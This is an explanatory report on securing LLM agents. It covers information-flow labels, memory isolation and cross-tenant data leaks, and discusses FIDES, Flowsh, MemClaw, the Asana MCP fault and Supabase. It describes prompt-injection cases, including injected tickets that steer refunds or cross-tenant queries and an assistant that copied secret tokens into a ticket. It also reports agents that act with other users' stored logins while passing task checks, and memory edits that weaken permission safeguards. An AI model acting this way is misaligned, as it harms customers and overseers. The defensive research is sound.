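If the agent also reads Birch's own ticket in the new session, the label becomes untrusted but the readers stay the same. The integrity rule blocks the refund, but the confidentiality rule still allows an email to Birch. The firm can answer a ticket after reading it, which a fence on email would prevent. Birch's ticket could still lead the agent to write something false in the email, but the email can't reveal anything Birch isn't permitted to read.

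The firm also has to decide whether an email must pass both rules or just one. Requiring both would block the reply to Birch's ticket. Kolluri and colleagues require only one, so an agent that has read nothing untrusted may send data to someone who is not on the list. They assume that the user intended the disclosure, since no attacker could have caused it. But the model could send Birch's record to Alder by mistake, and this policy would allow it. A firm that worries about sending one customer's data to another should apply the confidentiality rule to every email.

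A tool that both reads and sends data can leak it before the agent's label changes. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it out in a single call. A check on the agent's current label would allow the call, because the agent has not read the ledger yet. The paper's system checks the label the agent would have after the call, and checks again when the real result arrives.

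### How FIDES hides untrusted text

Under these rules, an ordinary agent that reads one untrusted email cannot take any consequential action for the rest of the session. FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, avoids much of this restriction by keeping untrusted text out of the planner's context window. Unlike CaMeL, FIDES lets the planner choose each step after seeing the results of the previous one.

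FIDES labels each field of a tool result separately. If a field's label is more restrictive than the planner's current label, FIDES hides the value in a variable, as in the dual LLM pattern. A support agent's planner might see a ticket's number and date, with a variable name such as #ticket_body in place of the text, and the planner's label stays the same. A rule can also treat a tool call's arguments differently, for example by requiring a trusted recipient for a message but accepting an untrusted body.

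When the planner's next step depends on what a variable contains, it can open the variable and take on its label, or have a quarantined model answer a question about it in a restricted form. FIDES records the form in the answer's label because the form limits how much information the answer can carry. A yes or no carries at most one bit, a choice from n options at most log₂ n bits, and free text has no such limit. A policy can then accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject an untrusted sentence.

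The support firm could ask whether a ticket disputes a charge. A one-word answer has no room for an injected instruction, so the planner can safely read it. The answer may still be false, as Kravchenko and colleagues point out about a similar mechanism in APPA, so a "yes" alone should not trigger a refund.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES, whose planner could still open untrusted variables. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against either. The table shows how many tasks the agents completed without attacks.

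| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

With checks on for both, FIDES completed on average about 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent. It did worse on travel, where the policy allowed many tools to run even after the agent had read untrusted text, and where GPT-4o often handled variables badly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's travel score rose from 41% to 68%, and its average lead grew to 16 points. With GPT-4o, the unprotected agent still completed far more tasks, averaging 84% against 50% for FIDES.

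The figure of zero successful attacks on FIDES excludes three that AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted as successes. The researchers judged these to be scoring errors or actions that their policy allowed. They had also labelled as untrusted every field that any attack in the benchmark used, and a real firm doesn't have a list of the fields attackers will use. FIDES restricts what data goes into a call but doesn't hide which calls the agent makes, so an attacker who can see the calls may infer a little private information.

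### Asking for approval less often

When a call breaks a rule, the agent can ask a person to approve it. Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons were unfair because they measured what protected agents could do without human help against the performance of unprotected agents, which would need constant supervision in practice. Kolluri and colleagues propose counting how often an agent has to ask for approval.

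The agent Prudentia adds three things to FIDES. The planner can see the labels and policies, so it can look for a plan that breaks no rules. It must give a reason before it opens a variable. It can also ask the user to endorse untrusted text, which relabels the text as trusted. Suppose an email contains a list of ten jobs. If the agent simply opens the email, the user must approve each job, but if the user endorses the email, the agent can do all ten without asking again.

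On AgentDojo with o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals across the tasks it completed, while FIDES needed 36.8. Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks, 73.2% against 75.7%. With o3-mini and no approvals, Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks, FIDES 50.1%, an ordinary agent with labels 35.5%, and an ordinary agent without labels 24.3%.

With endorsement, the user approves an email containing ten jobs once, instead of approving each job separately. If an attacker has added an eleventh job and the user misses it, the agent may do that job without asking. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people would catch every injection, so their results don't show how often this would happen.

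### Flowsh: labels for the command line

FIDES relies on tools with predictable effects, such as sending an email. Many agents also use a shell, a text interface for running commands. A single command can start other programs, read hundreds of files and contact several websites, and software can't reliably work out these effects from the command's text. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) therefore labels what a command actually does.

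Flowsh runs each command in a sandbox, where the command can reach files and the network only through monitored channels. Whenever the command opens a file or connects to a site, Flowsh joins the label of that file or site to the command's label. It keeps file changes in a temporary layer until the command finishes, then applies them if the policy allows and otherwise asks the user. It can't undo a network request, so it checks each one before sending it. Flowsh also stores labels with files, so if an agent saves untrusted text today, another agent that opens the file next month will inherit the untrusted label.

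The researchers compared Flowsh with three sandboxes that have fixed permissions and with a simple scheme that labels all shell output as untrusted and secret. They used 17 office and research tasks of their own and the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. In one setting, each system asked for approval whenever it could not guarantee an action was safe. In the other, nobody was available to approve anything. For the attacks, they assumed an attacker took full control of the model as soon as it read the injected text.

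| System | Own tasks completed, with approvals | Approvals per completed task | Terminal-Bench completed, with approvals | Approvals per completed task | Own tasks completed, no approver | Attacks that worked, no approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 96.1% | 6.7 | 77.5% | 9.7 | 94.1% | 51 of 51 |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 64.4% | 10.0 | 76.5% | 3 of 39 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 1.9% | 0 | 47.1% | 0 of 39 |
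| Simple labels | 60.8% | 1.8 | 67.8% | 9.4 | 35.3% | 0 of 32 |
| Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 67.8% | 0.4 | 58.8% | 0 of 40 |

Compared with the lax sandbox, Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task on the researchers' own tasks and 22.5 times fewer on Terminal-Bench. In 39 of 45 attacks, its first approval request was about the attack. When requests are rarer, users may consider each one more carefully than users of Anthropic's coding agent do. Those users approve about 93% of requests, according to a report that Kim and colleagues cite.

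Tasks took 17% to 34% longer with Flowsh than with the lax sandbox. Flowsh also raises some false alarms because it counts a file as read whenever a command opens it. A more serious limitation is that the tests used a perfect approver, and Kim and colleagues have not yet tested whether real people make better decisions with the information Flowsh gives them.

Without an approver, Flowsh completed all 24 runs of tasks that involved only trusted data or only public data. It completed 6 of 27 runs when the task involved both untrusted and confidential data. Handling one of the support firm's tickets usually involves both, since anyone can write a ticket and the customer's account is confidential.

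### Label creep

Alder's ticket blocked Birch's unrelated refund because the agent had read both in one session. This is label creep, in which restrictive labels spread through a system until they block useful actions. Under the join rule, a label can only become more restrictive, so a planning agent that works through tickets all day in one session will soon hold data that is untrusted and readable only by the firm.

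In a multi-agent system, how far a label spreads also depends on which agents talk to each other. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, using simulated agents and no language model. They generated more than 9,000 random tasks, each a set of tool calls in which some calls needed the results of others. They divided the calls among the agents and marked some calls as sensitive. An agent permanently took on the sensitive label when it made a marked call or received a message from an agent that had the label.

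They measured the loss for a task and a network as

loss = sensitive tool calls ÷ all tool calls

where a call counts as sensitive if it introduces the label or runs under it. Some loss is unavoidable, so they subtracted the loss in an ideal network, in which every two agents that need each other's results have a direct link. The remainder is the excess loss that the network itself causes.

The main comparison used five agents and tasks of 20 calls. With four sensitive calls, the fewest in this comparison, the excess loss was about 5 percentage points for a star, in which every message passes through a central agent. It was about 4 points for a hierarchy of managers and 3 points for a ring. Five points is one extra call per task under the sensitive label. A mesh, which links every agent to every other, did as well as the ideal network.

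Messages in a star or a hierarchy pass through intermediate agents, which pick up the label. The loss was therefore lower in denser networks, which have more of the possible direct links. The rank correlation between density and loss was −0.96, where −1 would mean that a denser network always had a lower loss. This correlation is strong, but it comes from only nine networks.

Spreading the work over more agents also reduced the loss, because each agent then held less data. But a mesh of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 links, so going from 5 agents to 20 increases the number of links to monitor from 10 to 190. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents took less work and reduced the loss in every network. The support firm could, for example, have one agent handle all the bank details.

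The simulation counts labels rather than failed tasks, so it doesn't measure how much useful work a firm would lose. It also assumes that an agent passing on a message absorbs the message's label. A central agent that forwarded FIDES-style variables without opening them would not need to absorb their labels, so a star network may have smaller losses in practice than in the simulation. Gregory and colleagues conclude that a better layout helps but can't prevent label creep, since even the ideal network had losses.

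Kravchenko and colleagues reduce the spread of restrictive labels by isolating individual reads. In APPA, an agent can start a temporary copy of itself to read untrusted content. The copy takes on the restrictive label, returns an answer from a fixed set of options, and is then discarded, while the original agent keeps its old label. No attack succeeded in 1,320 protected test runs, and agents completed between 64% and 91% of the tasks.

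Another approach is to estimate which inputs the model used. In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) do this by examining the model's attention, the mechanism that carries information from one part of the text to another. A model may attend to text without using it, so they trained a classifier on examples to tell the difference. They set its threshold to miss about 1% of the inputs that affected the output. At that setting, it removed 44–66% of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model. In an agent, it removed about half of the label creep.

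Only 12% to 14% of the inputs in the researchers' main dataset had no effect on the output, so most labels were justified. The 1% is an average that holds only if new inputs resemble the ones used to set the threshold, and an attacker would try to write text that doesn't resemble them. No attack got past the integrity rule in the researchers' own test, but Sightline replaces a strict guarantee with a statistical one.

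### Who may relax a label

Reading trusted data afterwards doesn't remove an untrusted label. If the planning agent reads Birch's ticket and then checks the billing records, it keeps the untrusted label because it has read the ticket. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that a call that fails one of these rules will still fail however much more the agent reads. For the call to go ahead, the agent has to obtain the value without the untrusted input, or somebody has to make an exception.

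A new session can calculate Birch's refund from the billing records alone, so that task needs no exception, but others do. These exceptions are called declassification, which means deliberately relaxing a label in a controlled way. Many researchers use the word only for releasing confidential data and use "endorsement" for the equivalent step with untrusted data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that authorising such exceptions securely is a long-standing problem. It suggests that a signature from a known maintainer might justify a less restrictive label on documentation, but only if a policy allows it.

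The model should not be able to authorise exceptions, since an attacker could then obtain them through prompt injection. *SafeFlow* (2026), a system for multi-agent workflows, lets a model point out relevant evidence, but the model's explanation can't authorise a release by itself. *Agent libOS* (2026) lets classifiers veto a release or refer it to someone else, but never approve one. Untrusted data could also influence exceptions indirectly, by determining whether a program reaches a step that endorses data. In Garby and colleagues' language, endorsement has no effect in that case, and it can never make secret data public.

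APPA gives the authority to named approvers, each with written limits on what they may permit. An approver can be a fixed rule, a person or a second model. Each ruling covers one exact call and leaves every label unchanged, so the next call needs a new ruling. Agent libOS similarly ties each release to a particular sender, recipient and content, and the release can be used only once.

A standing declassification would be more convenient but riskier. Kolluri and colleagues included endorsement in Prudentia but left out declassification, because whether private data should be released depends so much on the situation. They prefer to have a person approve each call. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, instead make declassification a separate action that leaves a record for auditors. The two approaches are compatible, and a firm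 that holds other companies' data would do well to use both.

### When the first label is wrong

All these checks depend on the labels data receives when it enters the system. If the support firm labels its whole billing system as trusted, the label also covers the company name Birch typed in at signup. An instruction hidden in the name would count as trusted, and so would everything the agents derived from it. The integrity rule would then approve the resulting refund, and the log would show that the call passed every check.

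Mistakes like this are easy to make because data rarely arrives with labels. Costa and colleagues infer who may read an email from its sender and recipients, though they acknowledge that someone may have shared it more widely. Flowsh gives everything on a website the same label, although a site like GitHub hosts text from millions of people. In its tests, Flowsh labelled package repositories, from which programmers download software, as trusted. If an agent that has read nothing untrusted installs a malicious package from one of them, Flowsh will treat the package as trusted too, and the policy used in the tests would let it send confidential files to any site.

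Costa and colleagues mention that a system could relabel a document as trusted after an injection classifier has passed it, but they warn that this can weaken the guarantees. The adaptive attacks on classifiers are a good reason to avoid it, because even if the system enforced the rule strictly, an attacker could satisfy it by getting past the classifier.

APPA handles unlabelled data more carefully. It marks the data as "unknown", which is neither trusted nor untrusted, and lets agents work with it. When a sensitive call depends on that data, an approved procedure must assign a real label, up to a limit set in advance. If no procedure applies, APPA refuses the call. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that this is as safe as labelling everything at the start, provided each procedure gives a label at least as strict as the correct one.

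## Shared memory: deciding what is stored and who reads it

A fresh session clears an agent's context window but not its stored memory, so a ticket from January can affect a refund in June. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a check on a single session can't cover both the storing of a memory and its later use. A reviewer would find only a harmless-looking note in January's session and an agent consulting its own records in June's.

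When a stored note overstates a claim, the error carries over into later sessions. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment by Mao and colleagues in which some stored notes stated a user's claim more confidently than the user had. When the researchers edited those notes, the agents relied on the claim less in a new session.

Agents also build new memories from old ones, so deleting the original mistake may not be enough. In an experiment by Shang and colleagues, an agent repeatedly derived new procedures from its earlier ones, some of which were harmful. Removing the harmful originals recovered little of the lost performance, while removing everything derived from them recovered more, but not all of it.

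### Choices at writing and reading

A firm can limit these problems both when an agent writes a memory and when an agent reads it. The table applies the main choices to Birch's ticket.

| Stage | Choice | At the support firm |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | What an agent may store | The disputed charge, but not a password that Birch pasted into the ticket |
| Writing | Whose name the memory carries | Birch's, not that of the agent that summarised the ticket |
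| Writing | What source it records | The ticket, with a note that nobody has checked the billing records |
| Reading | Who may retrieve it | Agents working on Birch's account |
| Reading | Whether it still applies | An old refund policy can explain a past decision but should not guide a new one |
| Reading | Whether it counts as fact | "Birch says the firm charged it twice", until somebody checks |

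Lin and colleagues write the rule about who may retrieve a memory as

R(q, π, M) ⊆ { m ∈ M : π ∈ scope(m) }

Here M is everything in memory, q is a query and π is the principal making it. R(q, π, M) is the set of memories the search returns, and scope(m) is the set of principals who may read memory m. The rule must hold for every query and every principal. A summary of several memories needs a separate check, because it can reveal information from any of them.

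### A live memory service

*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) tests how well MemClaw, a commercial memory service, enforces limits on which agents can read a memory. MemClaw's customers organise their agents into groups called fleets. A memory with agent scope can be read by one agent only, one with fleet scope by that agent's fleet, and one with tenant scope by all of the customer's agents. Under the researchers' rule, the service must check the full scope on every path by which an agent can read a memory.

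The test used four fleets of six agents within one tenant. One agent in each fleet stored two secrets, one scoped to its fleet and one scoped to itself. All 24 agents then tried to read all eight secrets, for a total of 192 attempts. The scopes should have blocked 164 of these: 144 by agents in other fleets, and 20 by agents seeking a fleet-mate's private secret.

When the agents requested a secret by its identifier, the service returned it in all 164 cases. These reads were permitted because the test used a tenant-wide key, which allows its holder to read everything in the tenant. In a smaller test, however, an agent fetched a memory from another fleet using its own key, which should have restricted it to its own fleet. The service had identified the agent correctly, but the code for fetching by identifier checked only the tenant and ignored the rest of the scope.

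The operator fixed this the next day. In a repeat test, agents with the same restricted access tried 36 times to fetch another fleet's memories and failed every time. Agents with permission to read across fleets still succeeded in all 36 of their attempts.

The agents also tried semantic search, which finds memories similar in meaning to a query. Each agent asked for results from its own fleet, but the search returned a secret outside the agent's scope in 72 of the 164 cases (43.9%). At least 52 of these leaks crossed between fleets, since only 20 of the 164 attempts came from the secret's own fleet. The search also missed the secret in 4 of the 28 cases where the agent was allowed to see it. These searches used the tenant-wide key too, so they tested the fleet filter rather than an agent's own permissions. The reported fix covered fetching by identifier, not search.

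In a separate test, an agent stored 40 facts for its fleet, and two agents outside the fleet each searched for all 40. None of the 80 searches found a fact, though with so few attempts the true leak rate could be as high as 4.6%. This is hard to reconcile with the 43.9%, because both tests used search. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so a firm should plan for the worse result.

Margalit and colleagues report that isolation between tenants held because the service checks the tenant on every path. However, they ran every test inside a single tenant, so they never tried to cross that boundary. They also built the service they evaluated, although they are open about its faults.

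The service reliably recorded where memories came from. The researchers stored 50 chains of four memories, each derived from the one before, and recovered every chain with the correct authors. The service was less reliable at correcting old facts. If the firm's memory records that Birch pays annually, and an agent later writes that Birch pays monthly, the service should mark the first memory as outdated. It did so in all 90 cases in which it accepted both statements. But its duplicate filter rejected 206 of 400 writes, partly because a correction repeats most of the words in the statement it corrects, and partly because the researchers' test sentences were repetitive. If the service rejects a correction, later agents will keep reading the old fact as current.

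### One user's habits in another user's answers

Scopes keep a memory from agents that shouldn't read it, but the memory can still mislead a coworker who is allowed to read it. In Yang and colleagues' hospital example, one user's definition of "last year" led to a wrong patient count for another user. The researchers wrote 34 such conventions, tested each on up to three tasks from other users, and ran every pairing three times. They used only tasks that the agent completed correctly without the convention in memory.

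Some conventions redefined a term, while others changed how the agent processed its results or which steps it took. In a simulated Slack workspace, for example, a user and the agent agreed that the general channel was only for official announcements. Another user then asked the agent to post a survey in the channel with the most members. The general channel had the most members, but the agent chose a different one, which halved the survey's reach.

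As a remedy, the researchers had a model rewrite each interaction before storage. The model kept the reusable content and removed personal preferences and conventions. If it could not separate the two, it stored nothing. The table shows the share of other users' results that still changed.

| What users shared | Without rewriting | With rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Past queries to MIMIC-III, a hospital database | 60% | 41% |
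| Past queries to eICU, an intensive care database | 71% | 33% |
| Conversations in the Slack workspace | 57% | 6% |

Rewriting nearly solved the problem for conversations but not for the databases, where the agent also stored the code it had used to answer each question. For instance, the rewriting model removed a user's request to round costs but left the rounding command in the code, which the agent then copied for the next user. Conventions about procedure were the hardest to remove because they shaped the whole program. On MIMIC-III, rewriting reduced their effect only from 44% to 41%.

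Users would have noticed few of the failures on eICU because, without rewriting, 98% of them were wrong answers and 2% produced no answer. Yang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, recording the user, task and scope of each stored item, rechecking an item before reusing it for somebody else, and writing new code from a cleaned description instead of copying old code.

### Stored passwords and their owners

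Copying another user's password is more serious than copying their rounding rule, because the agent can then act in the wrong account. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) studied this in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with 99 fictional users, by putting all 763 of the users' past logins in one shared memory. For 84.7% of the apps that a task required, the five notes retrieved for the agent included somebody else's login. This share ranged from 28.9% to 99.6% across 54 ways of writing and searching the notes, and only dividing the store by user reduced it to zero.

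The agents seldom used these logins. With notes retrieved from the shared store, a DeepSeek model acted in another user's account in at most 3 of 60 tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in none of 30. The researchers therefore separate three events: another user's login enters the context window (E), the agent acts with it (B), and the other user's account changes (S). In AppWorld, each event requires the one before, so the probability of harm is

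Pr[S] = Pr[E] · Pr[B | E] · Pr[S | B]

A deliberately difficult test measured the second factor. It replaced the user's own login for one app with another user's login, which was presented as one of the current user's records. Seven models each used the other user's login in 28 to 33 of 35 runs. DeepSeek used it in 31 runs and changed the other user's account in 10 of those, so its probability of harm was 1 × 31/35 × 10/31, or 29%.

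A benchmark that records only whether the agent finished its task can miss this harm. In 29 runs, an agent passed AppWorld's official check while using another user's access. In one of them, it bought the requested earbuds with the other user's saved card.

How the memory was worded made a large difference. The table shows how many of 35 runs used the other user's login.

| Wording of the stored login | DeepSeek | Claude Sonnet 5 | Grok 4.7 |
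|---|---|---|---|
| Record with no owner | 31 | 31 | 28 |
| Record with the owner's name at the end | 23 | 28 | 0 |
| Sentence about an earlier session, with no owner | 9 | 20 | 0 |
| The same sentence with the owner's name | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Adding the owner's name to the sentence cut misuse from 92 of 305 runs to 1 of 305 across all the models and tasks tested. An instruction to use only the requester's credentials helped less. When the records named no owner, it reduced misuse from 31 runs to 13 for DeepSeek and from 31 to 25 for Sonnet.

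But the name must be right. When every note wrongly named the current user as the owner, DeepSeek used the other user's login in 13 of 35 runs and Sonnet in 19. With a record that began with the wrong owner's name, DeepSeek used it in 32 runs and Sonnet in 30. The memory system should therefore take the owner from the authenticated session in which the agent learned the password, not from anything a user or model writes. So and colleagues recommend names only as a second layer of protection behind access control.

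A firm has little reason to store passwords in an agent's memory if the agent can look up the current user's password through an approved service. In their AppWorld tests, agents could always do this, and storing passwords in memory improved neither their success rate nor their costs. Agents without memory never acted in the wrong account in 500 runs.

### What users gain by sharing

Sharing can still be worthwhile, because an agent limited to one user's history must learn everything from that user. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao et al., 2026) presents ShareMem, which shares procedures between users and keeps preferences private. A model turns each user's experience into general guidance and adds it to a common pool. The guidance might tell a coding agent to look up the user's naming convention, without including anyone's convention. The agent then searches the current user's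 preferences, and the software prevents it from searching anyone else's.

Tests with four models compared ShareMem with the same memory system without sharing. On web tasks, sharing increased the proportion of correct steps by 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points. It increased the average success rate on delivery, shopping and travel tasks by 1.3 to 2.5 points, and a coding score by 0.2 to 2.9 points out of 100.

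These gains are modest and depend on how much the user's own agent already knows. The researchers varied this by assigning the same web tasks to different users. When agents had no experience of the website, sharing added 4.1 points. The gain fell to 1.3 points when about half the tasks involved a website the agent knew, and disappeared when nearly all did.

The quality of the shared experience also matters. Replacing human demonstrations with agents' own attempts lowered ShareMem's score by 5.9 points and the score without sharing by 1.5.

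Sharing preferences as well as procedures usually made the results worse. When agents could also see other users' preferences, labeled as hints from someone else, average success was lower than with ShareMem for all four models, on both service and coding tasks. In some failures, the agent applied another user's preference despite the label and an explicit instruction not to.

Hu and colleagues measured whether sharing helps agents finish tasks, not whether it discloses private information. ShareMem relies on a model to remove personal details from the shared guidance, and Yang and colleagues found that this can miss conventions embedded in code. That risk may be acceptable among coworkers, but the support firm should be more cautious about sharing anything learned from Alder's account with agents working for Birch.

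### Auditing writes or separating stores

Memory can also go wrong when an agent has only one user. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, studied OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that keeps its memories and standing instructions in files. A user might tell such an agent to skip a confirmation once, and the agent might record this as a permanent preference. To see how often ordinary use weakens safeguards in this way, the researchers simulated 24-turn conversations that contained no attack and scored the changes to each file as

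harm = W · (A + T + U) / 3

The three terms in brackets, A, T and U, each range from 0 to 3. A measures how much the change weakens the need for permission, T how much it widens the use of tools, and U how much it removes checks on independent action. W is 3 for files such as long-term memory and core instructions, 2 for the agent's identity and the user's profile, and 1 for short-term notes. The worst possible change to one core file scores 9, and the total is the sum of the scores for all changed files.

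Ordinary conversations scored between 3.9 and 6.7 on average, depending on the model. Planting an instruction sometimes made little difference. With Kimi K2.5, the most harmful kind of injection scored 4.64, compared with 4.52 for ordinary conversation. Conversations based on real chat logs scored lower but still produced risky changes with every model.

StateGuard, the researchers' defence, compares the files before and after each conversation. In its strongest version, three models check each change, and the software restores the old text if at least two flag it as dangerous. This reduced the average harm score from 4.4–6.4 to 0.14 or less. This version missed 4% to 5% of the harmful changes and cost less than half a cent per conversation.

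However, StateGuard also rolled back between 49% and 61% of the harmless changes. This makes its low harm scores less impressive, since a defence that rejected every change would score zero. Xu and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm doubtful changes instead of discarding them, but so many false alarms would probably cause approval fatigue.

Separate stores are a better defence against mixing up users because they don't depend on a model's judgement of each memory. Lin and colleagues report that Mudgal and colleagues blocked leaks between simulated users with separate stores, a search filter based on ownership, and an ownership check on the search results. The faults in MemClaw are a reason to prefer separate stores over a filter, since a filter can fail if a single path lacks a check. Separate stores do not remove every risk of memory disclosure.

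In OpenClaw, the risky memories came from the user's own conversations, so separate stores would not have helped. Auditing is useful there, particularly for the few memories that change what an agent may do without asking. The support firm could give Alder and Birch separate stores, keep a small shared store of procedures that an employee has reviewed, and audit any change to a standing rule, such as the rule for when a refund needs approval.

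If a bad memory gets through anyway, the firm can restore an earlier copy of the store. This doesn't undo what agents have done, such as paying Birch a refund. It can also bring back information that the firm has since deleted, or give access back to someone who has lost it. Lin and colleagues therefore require the restored copy to reflect current deletions and access rules.

Deleting a memory along with everything derived from it avoids a full restoration but can destroy much useful information. In tests by Ameur and colleagues, described in the same survey, the loss depended on how much text the model had read when it wrote each memory. Deleting 1% of the conversation turns erased 73% of the derived memories when the model summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it read four turns at a time.

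## Keeping one customer's data from another's agent

Separate memory stores keep notes about Birch away from Alder's agents, but the support firm probably still holds both customers' invoices in one database. Many online services store all their customers' data together and rely on software to return only the right tenant's rows. Agents add new ways for this to go wrong, although a widely reported failure in 2025 involved no prompt injection.

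### Asana's MCP fault

On 1 May 2025 Asana, which makes project management software, released an MCP server that let customers query their Asana data from chatbots and other AI tools. The product page, Asana's *MCP Server*, warned that the server was an experimental beta and that users might encounter bugs. On 4 June the company found a bug that could show one organisation's data to MCP users at another, and it took the server offline.

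The security company UpGuard (2025), which quoted Asana's notice to customers, reports that the bug could have exposed projects, teams, tasks and other objects, within the limits of the MCP user's permissions. Asana said no hack or malicious activity was involved, and there is no sign that anyone exploited the bug or looked at another organisation's data. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* reports that the bug affected about 1,000 of Asana's more than 130,000 paying customers.

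Asana notified customers of the bug on 16 June, 12 days after learning of it. On 5 June, the company's status updates, copied in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), had described the downtime as maintenance, and they didn't mention a bug until 16 June. The server returned on 17 June. Asana had reset every connection, so customers had to reconnect manually. It also asked them to review what they had accessed through the server and delete anything that wasn't theirs.

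Asana did not explain the coding error publicly at the time. Lyons, who covered the fault for The Register, found no details of the error in the company's incident report, and a spokesperson did not answer questions about it. Two security vendors have offered explanations. Adversa AI's *Asana AI Incident* attributes the fault to cached responses that the server returned without checking the tenant again. PointGuard AI's *Asana AI Feature Exposes Cross-Tenant Data via Logic Flaw* attributes it to a component it calls "multi-customer processing", apparently a misreading of the initials MCP. It also reports that customers saw other organisations' content in AI-generated summaries in late May, which conflicts with UpGuard's account. Neither vendor gives evidence from Asana, so both explanations are best treated as guesses.

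For up to 34 days, a shared server could return one tenant's data to another because of an ordinary programming mistake. Even a model that resisted every prompt injection would not have prevented this.

### When an agent can name the tenant

In ordinary software, a program often tells a service which tenant's data it wants. A request for invoices might include the argument `customer="Birch"`, and the service checks that the caller may see Birch's data before returning it. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) points out that this check rests on an unstated assumption that the caller's code determines the tenant it names. To change the tenant, an attacker would have to change the code or steal a credential. When an agent makes the request, the model writes the argument, and any text in the context window can influence it.

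The support firm's planning agent serves both Alder and Birch, so it is allowed to read both customers' records. If an injected instruction in one of Alder's tickets makes the agent request Birch's invoices, the service confirms that the agent may see Birch's data and returns them, even though every control is working as its programmer intended.

If E(p) is the set of tenants that principal p may access, and Rows(t) is all of tenant t's data, then one successful injection can reach

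Reachable(p) = ⋃ Rows(t), over every t in E(p)

This is everything the principal is entitled to access, however small the task. Most users of the system that Baig and colleagues studied are entitled to little, but someone who manages a large group of hotels is entitled to the data for every hotel in the group.

Baig and colleagues call the agent a stochastic deputy. Like Hardy's confused deputy, it has more authority than the current request needs, and because it is a language model, nothing guarantees that it will use the right part of that authority. They conclude that a security argument should not depend on the agent choosing the right tenant, and that the designer should remove that choice.

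### Five invariants

Three of the four researchers work for Fandaqah, a Saudi company that runs the hotel-management system they studied. Each hotel is a tenant. The researchers' design has five invariants, properties the system must always maintain.

**No tool accepts an argument that selects a tenant.** A tool for looking up bookings takes a status, a date and a limit on the number of results, but no hotel. Even an injection that controls everything the model writes therefore can't select another hotel. The design makes an exception for users with several hotels. A separate tool lists the user's hotels, and the server checks the selection against the user's entitlement. If the agent makes that selection, an injection could steer it, which brings back part of the problem.

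The entitlement comes only from a signed token issued by the login service. Any change to the token invalidates its signature, and the system ignores claims about the user's identity elsewhere in the request. The code must also read genuine tokens carefully. An early version accepted digits from any script, so group names that looked different to an administrator could refer to the same hotel.

**A layer below the tools adds the tenant filter.** If each tool's developer had to write the filter, n tools reading m tables would create up to n × m places to forget it. A tool without the filter returns other tenants' rows along with the right ones and shows no error.

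**The filter covers every table in a query.** Many queries join two tables, for example to show each booking with the guest's contact details, and a filter on the bookings doesn't restrict the guest records. In the hotel system, a returning guest's booking at one hotel could point to a record that another hotel had created. About two fifths of the links between tables crossed a tenant boundary at least once. In the worst case the researchers found, 15.72% of rows in one table pointed to another tenant's record, and every such record they inspected contained a name and a telephone number. Another link from the same table crossed in only 0.0014% of rows, so a builder has to measure each link to estimate the risk.

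**All results leave through one function that removes unneeded personal data.** It masks telephone numbers and email addresses and reduces dates of birth to a year. It leaves guests' names visible because a front desk needs to know who is arriving. The function deliberately has no setting to turn it off.

Baig and colleagues argue that these invariants confine an agent to its user's entitlement, but they don't give a machine-checked proof. Their argument also assumes that the entitlement is correct. If an administrator gives someone access to the wrong hotel, the system will let that person's agent access that hotel's data too.

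### Filtering in the database or in application code

Either the database or a module in the application can add the filter. Some databases, including PostgreSQL and SQL Server, have row-level security, which attaches a filter to a table so that every query returns only the permitted rows. MySQL, which the hotel system uses, lacks this feature, so the researchers built a substitute from views, which are stored queries that behave like tables. The application's account can read the filtered views but not the underlying tables.

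Application code can't restrict the database account in the same way. Instead, the researchers wrote a module that builds every query and adds the filter to each one. The part of the program that sends queries to the database rejects any that the module didn't build.

| | Database | Application code |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the database | A policy, or a view for each table | None |
| A tool's author forgets the filter | The database still applies it | The query fails with an error |
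| Some code connects without going through the module | The database refuses to read the underlying tables | The code can read every tenant's data |
| Median time for a query across 20 hotels | 1.5 seconds | 10.1 seconds |

Filtering in the database is safer, and in this system it was also faster. But Fandaqah's live system filters in application code, because changing the production database requires formal approval. The researchers tested the database views only on a local copy.

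MySQL also can't make the session's list of permitted hotels read-only, so an injected database command that reached the connection could change the list. SQL Server prevents this with a read-only session setting.

Database access rules help only if they apply to the agent's credential. *Systematization of Knowledge*, a survey of MCP security (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), describes a 2025 case involving the database service Supabase. A developer's AI assistant read a support ticket that contained an injected instruction. Row-level security kept support staff out of a table of secret tokens, but the assistant's credential bypassed it. The assistant copied the tokens into the ticket, where the attacker could read them.

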